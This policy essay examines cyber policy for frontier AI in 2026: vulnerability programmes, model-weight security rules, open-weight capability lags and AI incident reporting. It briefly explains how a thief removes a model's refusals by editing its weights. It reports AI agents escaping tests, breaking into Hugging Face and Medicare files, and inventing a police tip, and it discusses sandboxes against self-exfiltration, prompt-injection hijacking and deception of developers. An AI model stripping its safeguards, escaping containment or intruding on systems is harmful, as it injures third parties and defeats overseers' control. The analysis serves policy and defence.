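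A central store of unpatched flaws would also attract thieves. Anyone who copied it would have usable leads for attacking many products at once, until each maker finished its repair. The risk grows as unrepaired flaws accumulate, so a clearinghouse that collects reports faster than anyone can act on them could leave the country less safe. Dan Lorenc, who runs one of the rival industry schemes, saw the most value in a later step, when the government tells organisations about a flaw and what they can do about it. Unlike most volunteer maintainers, the government knows which industries foreign spies and criminals are attacking.

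In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) promised patching "at a speed and scale never seen before". It gave neither the number of flaws fixed so far nor a target. Moussouris recommended measuring repair times before the programme began, because without that baseline nobody would know whether it had helped.

### A binding rule on repair

CISA can order federal civilian agencies to repair their systems, and on 10 June it did so. CISA (2026) issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires agencies to repair high-risk flaws quickly and lets them put off the rest. Digital Watch's *CISA updates vulnerability remediation rules* lists the four criteria for judging the risk:

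- whether the affected system is exposed to attackers
- whether the flaw is in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited
- whether an attacker could automate the attack
- how much control or damage a successful attack would bring

For example, in November attackers began exploiting an OpenSSH flaw that let them log in to certain systems with any sufficiently long password. CISA added the flaw to the catalogue on 9 November and gave agencies three days to patch it.

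Sorting flaws this way makes sense because attackers use few of them. Of the roughly 95,000 flaws added to the standard public list this year, CISA had put only about 200 in its catalogue by mid-November. But a flaw enters the catalogue only after someone has noticed an attack. Suspected Chinese spies exploited a flaw in VMware's server software for more than two months before the software's maker released a fix, so a patching deadline could not have helped their victims during that time.

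Moussouris objects that at least two of the four criteria depend on the organisation, so a central body can't give a hospital and a bank the same repair order and be right for both. This objection is stronger against Gold Eagle than against the directive, which has each agency apply the criteria to its own systems. The directive's main weakness is that CISA can only encourage companies, hospitals and local governments, which own most of the systems that need repair, to follow it.

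### What the British figures measure

British ministers often cite a fall in repair times from 50 days to eight. The improvement came from an ordinary scanning service, and the government announced the result in February, before Mythos Preview existed. Yet in a speech on 12 October, reported by Infosecurity Magazine, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan used the figure to introduce plans for frontier AI to find flaws in government systems.

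The Vulnerability Monitoring Service checks the internet-facing systems of about 6,000 public bodies for known weaknesses, tells the owners how to fix them, and follows up until they do. The Record's *After years of government cyber trouble, UK turns to automated scanning* reports that the median repair time of eight days applies only to critical weaknesses related to internet domains. For other flaws, the median fell from 53 days to 32. The government did not disclose whether successful attacks had become rarer. Still, the service deals with about 400 confirmed flaws a month, a better record of repair than most AI programmes can show, and this is probably due in large part to the follow-up.

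The government's frontier AI pilot was separate and much smaller. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan their own published code with AI models. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings for £13,000 in computing charges, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. In the most notable case, an outsider could have posted a specially written comment on a proposed code change and made the government's automated system run its contents.

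The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they patched more than 400 flaws, but the centre claims less. Some findings were already known and covered by other protections, and departments patched the critical and high-risk ones they thought an attacker could exploit. The centre concluded that "finding isn't the same as fixing". It now plans to extend the pilot to more departments and to unpublished code.

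### Who gets protected first

In all of these programmes, someone decides which defenders get access first. Anthropic chose its own partners, and for most of the June group it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Under the executive order, the US government helps choose who gets early access, without published criteria. In either case, a company that competes with a partner or is out of favour in Washington cannot appeal.

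Supporters of early access can reply that most of the benefit is shared. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, a school in Kenya gets the same update as a bank in New York. This is true of common software, and is a good reason to give its makers access before its users. It is less true of systems that an organisation has built or configured for itself, since nobody else will look for their flaws. Patches can even make things worse for people who install them late.

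Smaller states mostly have to wait for access. Anthropic's June group covered more than 15 countries, which leaves out most of the world. NCSC New Zealand advises its defenders that existing security controls remain the best protection and asks them to check that these still work. The advice is sound, but a country with nothing better to offer would probably say the same. Waiting may do less harm than it seems to. In the British pilot, many models at or near the frontier performed about equally well at scanning code when people set up the work properly, so a smaller state could start with models already on sale.

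The same finding weakens the case for restricting a single model, because keeping Mythos Preview from the public denies attackers less if other models can find many of the same flaws. Anthropic agrees that public models can find large numbers of flaws, but says they miss the most sophisticated ones and are worse at exploiting them. Mythos Preview's advantage will be brief, since open-weight models are only months behind on cyber tasks. Early access still seems worthwhile to me for protecting heavily used software whose makers can patch it quickly, but it does much less for a volunteer project that gets a few hundred reports and no extra help.

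Intelligence agencies complicate this further because they can exploit unrepaired flaws. The NSA helped set up the clearinghouse and also breaks into foreign systems. In 2017, criminals spread the WannaCry malware using EternalBlue, an attack tool that Microsoft said had been stolen from the NSA, and hospitals in England had to cancel appointments. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, so slow installation of the patch was also partly to blame.

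The US government has a procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Its published charter favours disclosure but allows exceptions, and the public can't check individual decisions. AI weakens the argument for keeping a flaw secret, since a rival with a similar model is more likely to find it too. A simple precaution would be to send every report to the software's maintainer at the same time as the clearinghouse. An agency could still use the flaw until the maintainer patched it, but could not prevent the repair by staying silent.

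### How the Wassenaar controls caught defenders

Governments have tried before to keep hacking tools from the wrong people, and they harmed defenders by mistake. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of states that agree on common lists of weapons and sensitive technology, which each member controls through its own export laws. In December 2013, its 41 members added "intrusion software" to the lists to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

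The definition of intrusion software covered programs that evade a computer's defences to extract data, alter it or run outside instructions. The members controlled the systems used to create, deliver or operate such software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a small attack to prove that it is real. Explaining that attack to a software maker abroad could count as exporting technology for developing intrusion software, and so could require a licence. Getting a licence can take weeks, during which the flaw stays open.

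In May 2015 the US Commerce Department proposed rules to apply the controls, and many security companies and researchers objected. The legal difficulties led Hewlett-Packard to withdraw that year from a hacking contest in Tokyo, where entrants demonstrate new flaws so that makers can repair them. The department dropped its draft, and the United States went back to renegotiate, with Moussouris among its technical advisers. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The US version of the rules took effect only in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

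The Commerce Department's directive of June 2026 on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had a similar defect because it restricted access by nationality. An exemption like the one from 2017 would help, but it would be harder to enforce for a model. A report about one flaw has a fairly clear purpose, whereas someone given a model for defensive work can also use it for an attack. The developer would have to check what approved users do with the model as well as who they are.

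## Protecting models from theft

Developers can check who uses a model, and for what, only while it runs on their own servers. Someone who steals the weights can run a copy elsewhere, without most of the safeguards.

### What the thief leaves behind

A developer can protect a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers that block harmful answers, monitoring customers and banning those who misuse the service, and keeping the option of withdrawing the model. The classifiers and customer monitoring are separate software, so a thief who has the weights can run the model without them. Withdrawing the model doesn't switch off the thief's copies.

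A stolen model still refuses some requests, because that behavior is part of its weights, but the thief can remove it. One way is to train the model further on examples in which it complies. Another is to edit the weights directly, which CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* calls "model abliteration". To do this, the thief gives the model some requests that it refuses and some that it answers, then compares its internal calculations to find a pattern that accompanies refusal. Suppressing that pattern leaves a model that rarely refuses but keeps most of its other abilities.

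Someone who steals a frontier model's weights still needs specialised chips to run it, which rules out many petty criminals. A government or large criminal group could buy or rent the chips. If the thief published the weights, anyone with suitable hardware could use the model, and nobody could recall all the copies.

### From promise to legal duty

In 2023 US developers promised to protect unreleased model weights, and since 2 August 2025 the EU AI Act has required something similar. Article 55 obliges developers to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training a model took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a level that frontier models exceed. Recital 115, which helps to interpret the duty, extends the protection across the model's whole lifecycle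 where appropriate, but neither passage defines "adequate".

The European Commission could not enforce the duty for another year. From August 2026, it can demand information, inspect models or order recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall takes a model off the European market but doesn't remove stolen copies, so the Commission has to find weak security before a model is stolen.

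Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its safety and security chapter. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission and the member states accept it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign, such as Meta, still has the duty under Article 55 and must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting it.

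Under the code's Commitment 6, each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The signatory then adopts a list of measures, or alternatives that achieve the same aims. For unreleased models, it has to:

- register every device and location that holds the weights, with an alarm if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
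- encrypt the weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage
- restrict access to people and software that need it, and check those permissions at least every six months
- run background checks on staff and contractors who could get access
- harden the software interfaces to the weights, for instance by limiting how fast data can leave
- run models in sandboxes so that they can't copy themselves out

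Limiting how fast data can leave a data centre works because a model's weights are much larger than the text it produces. A thief would need about 12 days to copy one terabyte of weights at one megabyte per second, and more than three years at ten kilobytes per second. A busy service has to send its customers a lot of text, so the developer can't set the limit very low for a whole data centre. But even 12 days gives the security team some time to notice the theft.

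The measure on sandboxes treats the model as a possible insider threat. Although it appears in a list of cybersecurity measures, it is a precaution against loss of control. It probably looked more speculative in July 2025 than a year later, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

The code is weaker on verification. It calls for independent security reviews if the company's "internal expertise is inadequate", which the company itself would presumably judge. Signatories report their security goals and measures to the EU's AI Office, which can ask questions, but the public doesn't see the full reports.

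Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. These are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The framework must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders as well as outsiders. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's text closely, and that law takes effect in January 2027.

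These state laws don't set a minimum standard of protection. A company that published a weak plan and followed it would comply, although the plan might embarrass it. The European code sets a higher standard because it lists specific measures, but the Californian law lets customers, journalists and rivals read what a company has promised. A company can use one document for both, and METR (2025) has drafted a template that draws on the code and SB 53.

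### How much protection is adequate

The most common scale for weight security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur et al., 2024), a report by the research organisation RAND. The report defines five security levels by the strongest attacker that each should stop. The EU code cites it as an example of guidance that companies can use to describe their security.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Attackers' budget for one operation |
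|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion |

Because the levels depend on what attackers can do, a company's level can fall even if its defences stay the same. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy, UK AISI's unmonitored test network, cost well under the $1,000 that a level 1 attacker can spend. Amateurs can't use the model without its safeguards, but Help Net Security reports that the models in that test designed experiments and built their own tools, which used to require a skilled and expensive person. Defences that would have stopped an amateur in 2024 may not stop one who has such a model.

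Companies say little about which level they have reached. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a personal estimate and warned that such information is "not publicly stated anywhere". Anthropic made one of the clearer claims in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and said its new protections should stop most criminal groups and corporate spies. The claim did not cover the most sophisticated insiders or any state that specifically targeted the company. On RAND's scale that is roughly level 3 at best. The claim is also more than a year old, and Anthropic was describing its own work.

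No public audit appears to have assigned a security level to any frontier developer. Secrecy is partly justified, since a detailed report on a company's defences would help attackers. But an auditor could publish only the level, which would give regulators useful information with very little benefit to thieves.

Level 5 was out of reach when RAND defined it, and its researchers thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. Some of those researchers have since proposed a national "sprint" towards level 5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. Another group has drafted the first revision of a standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). Digital Watch's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy warns of frontier AI cybersecurity risks* reports that, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, another think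 tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, urged the White House to strengthen protection of model weights.

These proposals suggest that the most determined states could probably still steal a frontier model. A European regulator that read "adequate" as level 5 would therefore require security that might be beyond any company. Level 3 is a more realistic minimum today, but it seems too low for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI rates Critical for hacking and which a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to want.

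### A separate duty for products

The AI Act also has a cybersecurity rule for products, Article 15, which covers high-risk AI systems, such as one that controls the pumps at a waterworks. Once the article applies, the provider will have to make each system accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. The system will have to resist outsiders who try to change how it behaves, including by poisoning its training data or giving it inputs designed to cause mistakes.

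Article 15 protects the people who depend on the system, while Article 55 is mainly meant to keep a dangerous model away from people who would misuse it. For example, a waterworks could run safely on a model even if a foreign state had stolen the model's weights.

Many high-risk systems will also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products. To save manufacturers from proving the same thing twice, Article 12 of that law treats a product as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if three conditions are met. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements, the manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities as that law requires, and the product's EU declaration of conformity must show that it reaches the level of protection in Article 15.

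For the pump controller, the manufacturer might show that it ships the product with secure settings, supplies updates and has considered attacks on the AI component. The manufacturer would still have to prove under the AI Act that the system is accurate and robust, for example that it copes with a flood. This shortcut applies only to Article 15. The developer of the underlying model can't use a customer's compliant product as evidence that it protects its weights.

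### The months that protection buys

Protecting a frontier model's weights keeps its abilities from attackers only until someone releases an equally capable model that anyone can download. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) estimated how long that takes. AISI gave two leading open-weight models 70 of its narrower hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for older closed models with similar scores.

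GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the simulated network The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older. The institute based its estimate of 4 to 7 months on these comparisons.

DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that network than the headline range implies. It scored below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for hacking, so on this test it was more than seven months behind the frontier. But a full run cost only about $1.19, compared with $85 for the Claude Opus models, and when the model refused a task, the testers usually only had to ask again.

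Later results show a similar or longer gap. In July, Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, the test of turning known flaws into attacks, while the leading US models averaged 76 per cent. The US models achieved the most serious outcome, running code of their choice on the target, in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 never did. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index of cyber tests from the research organisation Epoch AI and found that the newer GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind closed models.

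However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. No model had completed it before April. An attacker who can try repeatedly may care more about the first success than the average, so for some purposes the gap is shorter than these estimates.

If the 4-to-7-month lag held for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, open-weight models would match its hacking ability between January and April 2027. UK AISI warns against assuming that it will, because its July results don't show whether open-weight models can repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April. Its tests also probably understate the ability of open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

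A delay of a few months is still useful, though mostly for projects with enough staff to fix their flaws in that time. The case for guarding weights is therefore stronger when governments and companies use the delay to fix flaws.

The European code exempts companies from protecting a model against theft if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that people can download. This makes sense because a thief would gain little from the weaker model. But the code doesn't specify which capabilities count. The open-weight model Kimi K3 does well on many general tests and much worse on hacking, so a closed model could be weaker than Kimi K3 overall and still be more useful to a criminal. The AI Office should compare models on each dangerous capability before it accepts that a company may stop protecting a model.

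### Copying without stealing the weights

A rival can also acquire a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. This may violate the developer's terms of service, but it doesn't require breaking into a data centre, and encrypting the weights doesn't prevent it.

Meserole told Congress that efforts to secure US critical infrastructure would fail unless the government also dealt with hostile distillation. One of his concerns is that rivals will openly release models copied this way, without the original safeguards. Kimi K3 is some evidence for the concern about safeguards, since it helped testers with exploits and simulated attacks when asked. However, the developers that fund Meserole's organisation lose business to cheaper copies.

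It is less clear that distillation passes on the most dangerous skills. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best answers from Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's test results fit this accusation. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a company copying Fable would collect many answers on programming but few on exploits. Its model would be good at general work but comparatively weak at cyberattacks, as Kimi K3 is.

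These results don't establish that Moonshot copied anything, because they would also appear if it had put less effort into its model's hacking skills. Kratsios also alleged that the company had access to export-controlled Nvidia chips, which could explain some of its progress without distillation. But if The Decoder is right, classifiers protect a model's hacking skills from copying as well as from misuse. Someone who steals the weights gets those skills anyway, which is a reason to guard the weights even if rivals can copy most of a model's ordinary abilities.

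Know-how is even harder to contain, because a person can pass some of it on in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design ideas that make models better, which exist in code, messages and employees' heads. It identifies 44 ways of obtaining such knowledge and proposes five security levels for it, similar to those for weights. The strictest levels could hinder research, because scientists who can't discuss their work will find fewer mistakes in it.

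### What secrecy costs researchers

Outside researchers often need more than a model's answers. They may want to examine or alter its internal calculations to find out why it refuses a request or whether it has learned to deceive its testers. UK AISI acknowledges that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. If companies don't share weights with anyone, only their own staff can do this work on the most capable models, and outsiders can't check the results.

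Restrictions on models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use Claude models to reverse-engineer the July break-in, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. CBS News reports that the company used open-weight models instead. That month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Many of these companies benefit commercially from open models, but the Hugging Face case supports their argument. A programme that lifts some safeguards for verified professionals could also have helped if Hugging Face had already been in it.

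Supporters of tight security answer that researchers can study a model without taking a copy. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and approved researchers send experiments and get the results. Samwald and colleagues adopted this idea for evaluations under the European code. Signatories must give qualified outside evaluators adequate access, which can include the model's internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' tests without permission. Under the code, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, about four weeks and close to the maximum that the US executive order allows.

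Supervised access seems good enough for answering a defined question, such as whether a model can help someone attack a power grid. But detailed internal data can help a dishonest researcher reconstruct parts of a model, so evaluators need good security of their own. The bigger weakness is that the company chooses the evaluators, and a university team that wants to test an idea the company may not like has no right to access under these provisions. Companies could help such teams at little risk by sharing the weights of older models that open-weight models have surpassed in every dangerous capability.

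## What counts as an AI incident and who must report it

A company that runs a model on its own servers keeps the records of what the model does. If one of its AI agents breaks into someone else's computer system, those records may be the only way to explain the breach, and sometimes the only evidence that it happened. But most cyber law requires the organisation that suffered the breach to report it.

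### What the victim can see

Suppose an agent under test at an AI company copies files from a clinic's server. The clinic's logs contain some requests from a rented cloud machine. If someone at the clinic notices them, the clinic may be legally required to report a breach, although it can say very little about the cause. The AI company probably has a transcript of the agent's commands and some of its reasoning, but most cyber laws don't require the company to report the incident because its own systems are intact.

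Requiring victims to report suits ordinary attacks, because criminals and spies don't report themselves. An AI developer is an identifiable company, so a law could require it to report what its agents did. But the developer, like the victim, may not know what they did, since an agent can run thousands of commands that no person reads.

Nobody has a reliable count of such events. An executive of the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the real number at more than 80. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that some of the developers' own researchers think hundreds or even thousands of agents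 may have escaped from tests over the summer. These figures differ partly because they count different things, but mostly because so little was being measured.

### The definitions of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA introduced "control incident" as an official US term in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published on 16 October 2026. In a control incident, one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits an operator has set on the task, or the measures it uses to keep people in charge. The limits can be implicit, so a company need not have written a rule against breaking into other people's servers. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

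A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of doing so.

The agencies compare the new term with the existing US definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers events that endanger a computer system or its information without lawful authority, and breaches of law or security policy. In a cybersecurity incident, a system or its information is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source. One event can be both, or only one of the two:

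- An attacker hides instructions in an email, and the agent that reads it sends out confidential files. This is a cybersecurity incident only.
- An agent breaks into another company's server, although nobody told it to. This is both.
- An agent sends the police an invented tip. This is a control incident, but nobody's computer system has come to harm. TechRadar reports that one of Anthropic's models did this in Philadelphia on 18 July, and that the tip went undetected for 72 days.
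- An agent tries to reach a forbidden server, and a firewall stops it. This is probably a near miss, if the attempt could foreseeably have succeeded.

The email case falls outside the new term because of the word "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the agent to act. The agencies therefore treat an agent as instructed if an attacker has hijacked it through prompt injection, or if someone has deliberately built a backdoor (a hidden way to trigger chosen behaviour) into its model.

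It makes sense to exclude hijacked agents because an attacker is directing them. The first task is to keep the attacker out, and cyber law already covers the attack. Counting hijackings together with unprompted break-ins would also make it harder to tell how often agents overstep their limits on their own. TechRadar objects that the exclusion leaves a blind spot for companies that might become victims. That seems overstated, since a victim of a hijacked agent has still suffered a cybersecurity incident.

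In practice, nobody may know at first whether an attacker was involved. Investigators might need weeks to find the message that hijacked an agent, or to be confident that none exists. The definition is better suited to classifying an incident afterwards than to deciding whether to report it, because a developer that waits until it can classify the event will warn the victim too late.

Mistaken instructions are also hard to classify. In some of Anthropic's cases, a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner left test machines connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anthropic could say that the models were following instructions to attack, or that nobody had instructed them to attack real organisations. The agencies' examples suggest this is a control incident, because they include an agent that exploits a misconfiguration "introduced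 by human error". But they don't cover an operator that gives an agent false information about its targets.

"Significant" is also vague, and the agencies have left a severity scale for future work. Until there is one, two companies with identical incidents can publish different totals, and the company that searches more thoroughly for incidents will appear to have worse agents.

### What the US agencies ask developers to do

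The document recommends that developers tell affected parties, the government and the public about incidents. According to National Law Review's summary, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including parties that were not its final target. They should also give victims' investigators timelines and transcripts, which victims usually can't get otherwise.

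After making any legally required reports, developers should voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to the NSA's AI security centre. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on the system it got into. Developers should also inform the public, where appropriate, "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies also recommend that developers set up a channel for outsiders' reports, since a victim may notice an intrusion first but not know whom to call.

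These practices would cover most of what victims need if developers followed them. But they are voluntary and written mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. TechRadar points out that none of the known victims was doing either when an agent reached it. Victims can therefore hope that developers follow the practices, but cannot require them to.

### Who must report, to whom and how fast

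Reporting rules differ partly because they serve different purposes. Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that policymakers who want to harmonise the rules should tie reporting to public policy purposes. For example, a warning to other possible victims is most useful within hours, while a lesson for other developers can wait until the cause is known.

The table leaves out data protection laws, which have their own deadlines when a breach exposes personal information.

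| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Developers that have signed it | The same harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | The same | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
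| NIS2 | Operators of essential and other important services | Significant incidents affecting their services | National incident response team or regulator | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
| Cyber Resilience Act (reporting duties since 11 September 2026) | Manufacturers of connected products | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 |
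| US CIRCIA rules (not yet in force) | Larger companies in critical sectors, and some smaller ones | Substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | CISA | 72 hours for incidents, 24 for ransoms |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Frontier developers | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
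| China's incident reporting measures (since November 2025) | Network operators | Incidents above a set level of severity | Sector regulator and police for critical infrastructure, the provincial cyberspace authority for most others | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 for most others |

NIS2, the CIRCIA rules and the Chinese measures require the victim to report an incident. The AI Act, its code of practice and the two state laws require the developer to report. The Cyber Resilience Act requires a report from the maker of the product that the attacker exploited, usually a third party. Reporting deadlines generally start when the reporting organisation learns of the event or has good reason to believe it has happened.

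The US Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but it does not bind companies until CISA's rules take effect. CISA sent the final rules to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and they were still under review on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form as CIRCIA Rule Awaits White House*. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected start date. CISA estimated that its 2024 draft would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*.

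Even if the reporting requirement covered 316,000 organisations, an AI developer would probably not have to report a break-in by its agent at another company, because National Law Review explains that a company has to report an incident that it "experiences". That wording would cover the theft of the developer's own weights, for instance.

California's law does apply to developers, but its threshold is very high. A "critical safety incident" is one of these:

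- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

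An agent that quietly reads a hospital's records would meet none of these conditions unless it also deceived its developer. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, but it applies only to events that must be reported.

The AI Act's own list of serious incidents also concentrates on grave harm: deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, but it has no practical effect until the high-risk rules apply. The Code of Practice is more useful for intrusions because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying out its own weights. A signatory must report a breach when it has reason to suspect that its model caused it.

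The Cyber Resilience Act has a gap that its drafters probably didn't foresee. It counts a flaw as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a "malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. If an AI agent used the flaw without being told to, a manufacturer could argue that no malicious actor was involved. Reporting it would still be safer, since an attacker could soon use the same flaw.

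China's rules avoid this problem because they don't depend on anyone's intentions. The Cyberspace Administration of China's measures cover harm to networks or data from attacks, human factors, software defects and other causes. An operator that doesn't yet know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later. For most operators, the reporting threshold is a "relatively major" incident, such as one that leaks the personal information of more than a million people.

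The Chinese measures set the shortest deadlines in the table, but they apply to whoever operates the affected network in China. If a foreign developer's agent broke into a Chinese company's network, the company might have four hours to report an intrusion it couldn't explain, and the developer would have no duty under these measures to explain it. A Chinese developer whose agent broke into a foreign network generally wouldn't have a duty either, unless the intrusion also harmed its own systems.

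### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

If nobody instructed the agent to do this, the event was both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident under the US agencies' definitions. Their advice to notify the affected party would have suited this case, but they published it five weeks after OpenAI had notified Australia.

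Services Australia, the victim, which runs Medicare's online services, had the clearest existing duty to report. Under Australian privacy law, a government agency must notify the regulator and the people affected if unauthorised access to their personal information is likely to cause serious harm. That duty would have applied only if the files contained personal information. And if Services Australia hadn't noticed the access itself, it had nothing to assess until OpenAI contacted it.

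The duty in the table that came closest to covering OpenAI was in the EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed. Under the code, OpenAI should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. It isn't clear that opening these files was "serious" in the code's sense, or that the code covers harm confined to Australia. Even if the code did apply, the report would have gone to the EU's AI Office, which would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government.

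The other rules didn't apply. OpenAI is subject to California's law, but there is no public evidence of the death, injury, catastrophic damage or deception of the company that would trigger a report. New York's law wasn't in effect, and neither were the CIRCIA rules, which wouldn't cover an Australian agency anyway. NIS2 and the Chinese measures cover operators elsewhere. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties began one day after OpenAI told the Australian government. So no rule in the table clearly obliged anyone to warn Services Australia.

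A shorter deadline would have helped only to a limited extent, because more than half of the delay came before OpenAI discovered the access. OpenAI told the government 84 days after the event. Discovery took 44 of those days if it happened on 1 August, or 74 if it happened on 31 August. With a five-day deadline, the warning would have come 49 to 79 days after the event. A 15-day deadline would have made it earlier only if OpenAI had discovered the access before 26 August.

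The largest part of the delay was therefore the time OpenAI took to notice. During those weeks, Services Australia may have lost the chance to check its logs while they were complete, look for other unauthorised access, and warn people if their information was at risk. OpenAI also deserves criticism for the delay after it noticed, because it could have sent a short warning immediately and investigated afterwards.

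Other developers were also slow. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm a May breach by one of its Gemini models. The article's author recommends that companies keep their own audit logs for longer, since an AI developer may not contact them until months after a breach. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but the advice is sensible, and companies can follow it without waiting for a new law.

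### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face was the first to notice, and it disclosed the breach on 16 July, before anyone had identified the cause. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, which investigated the episode, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

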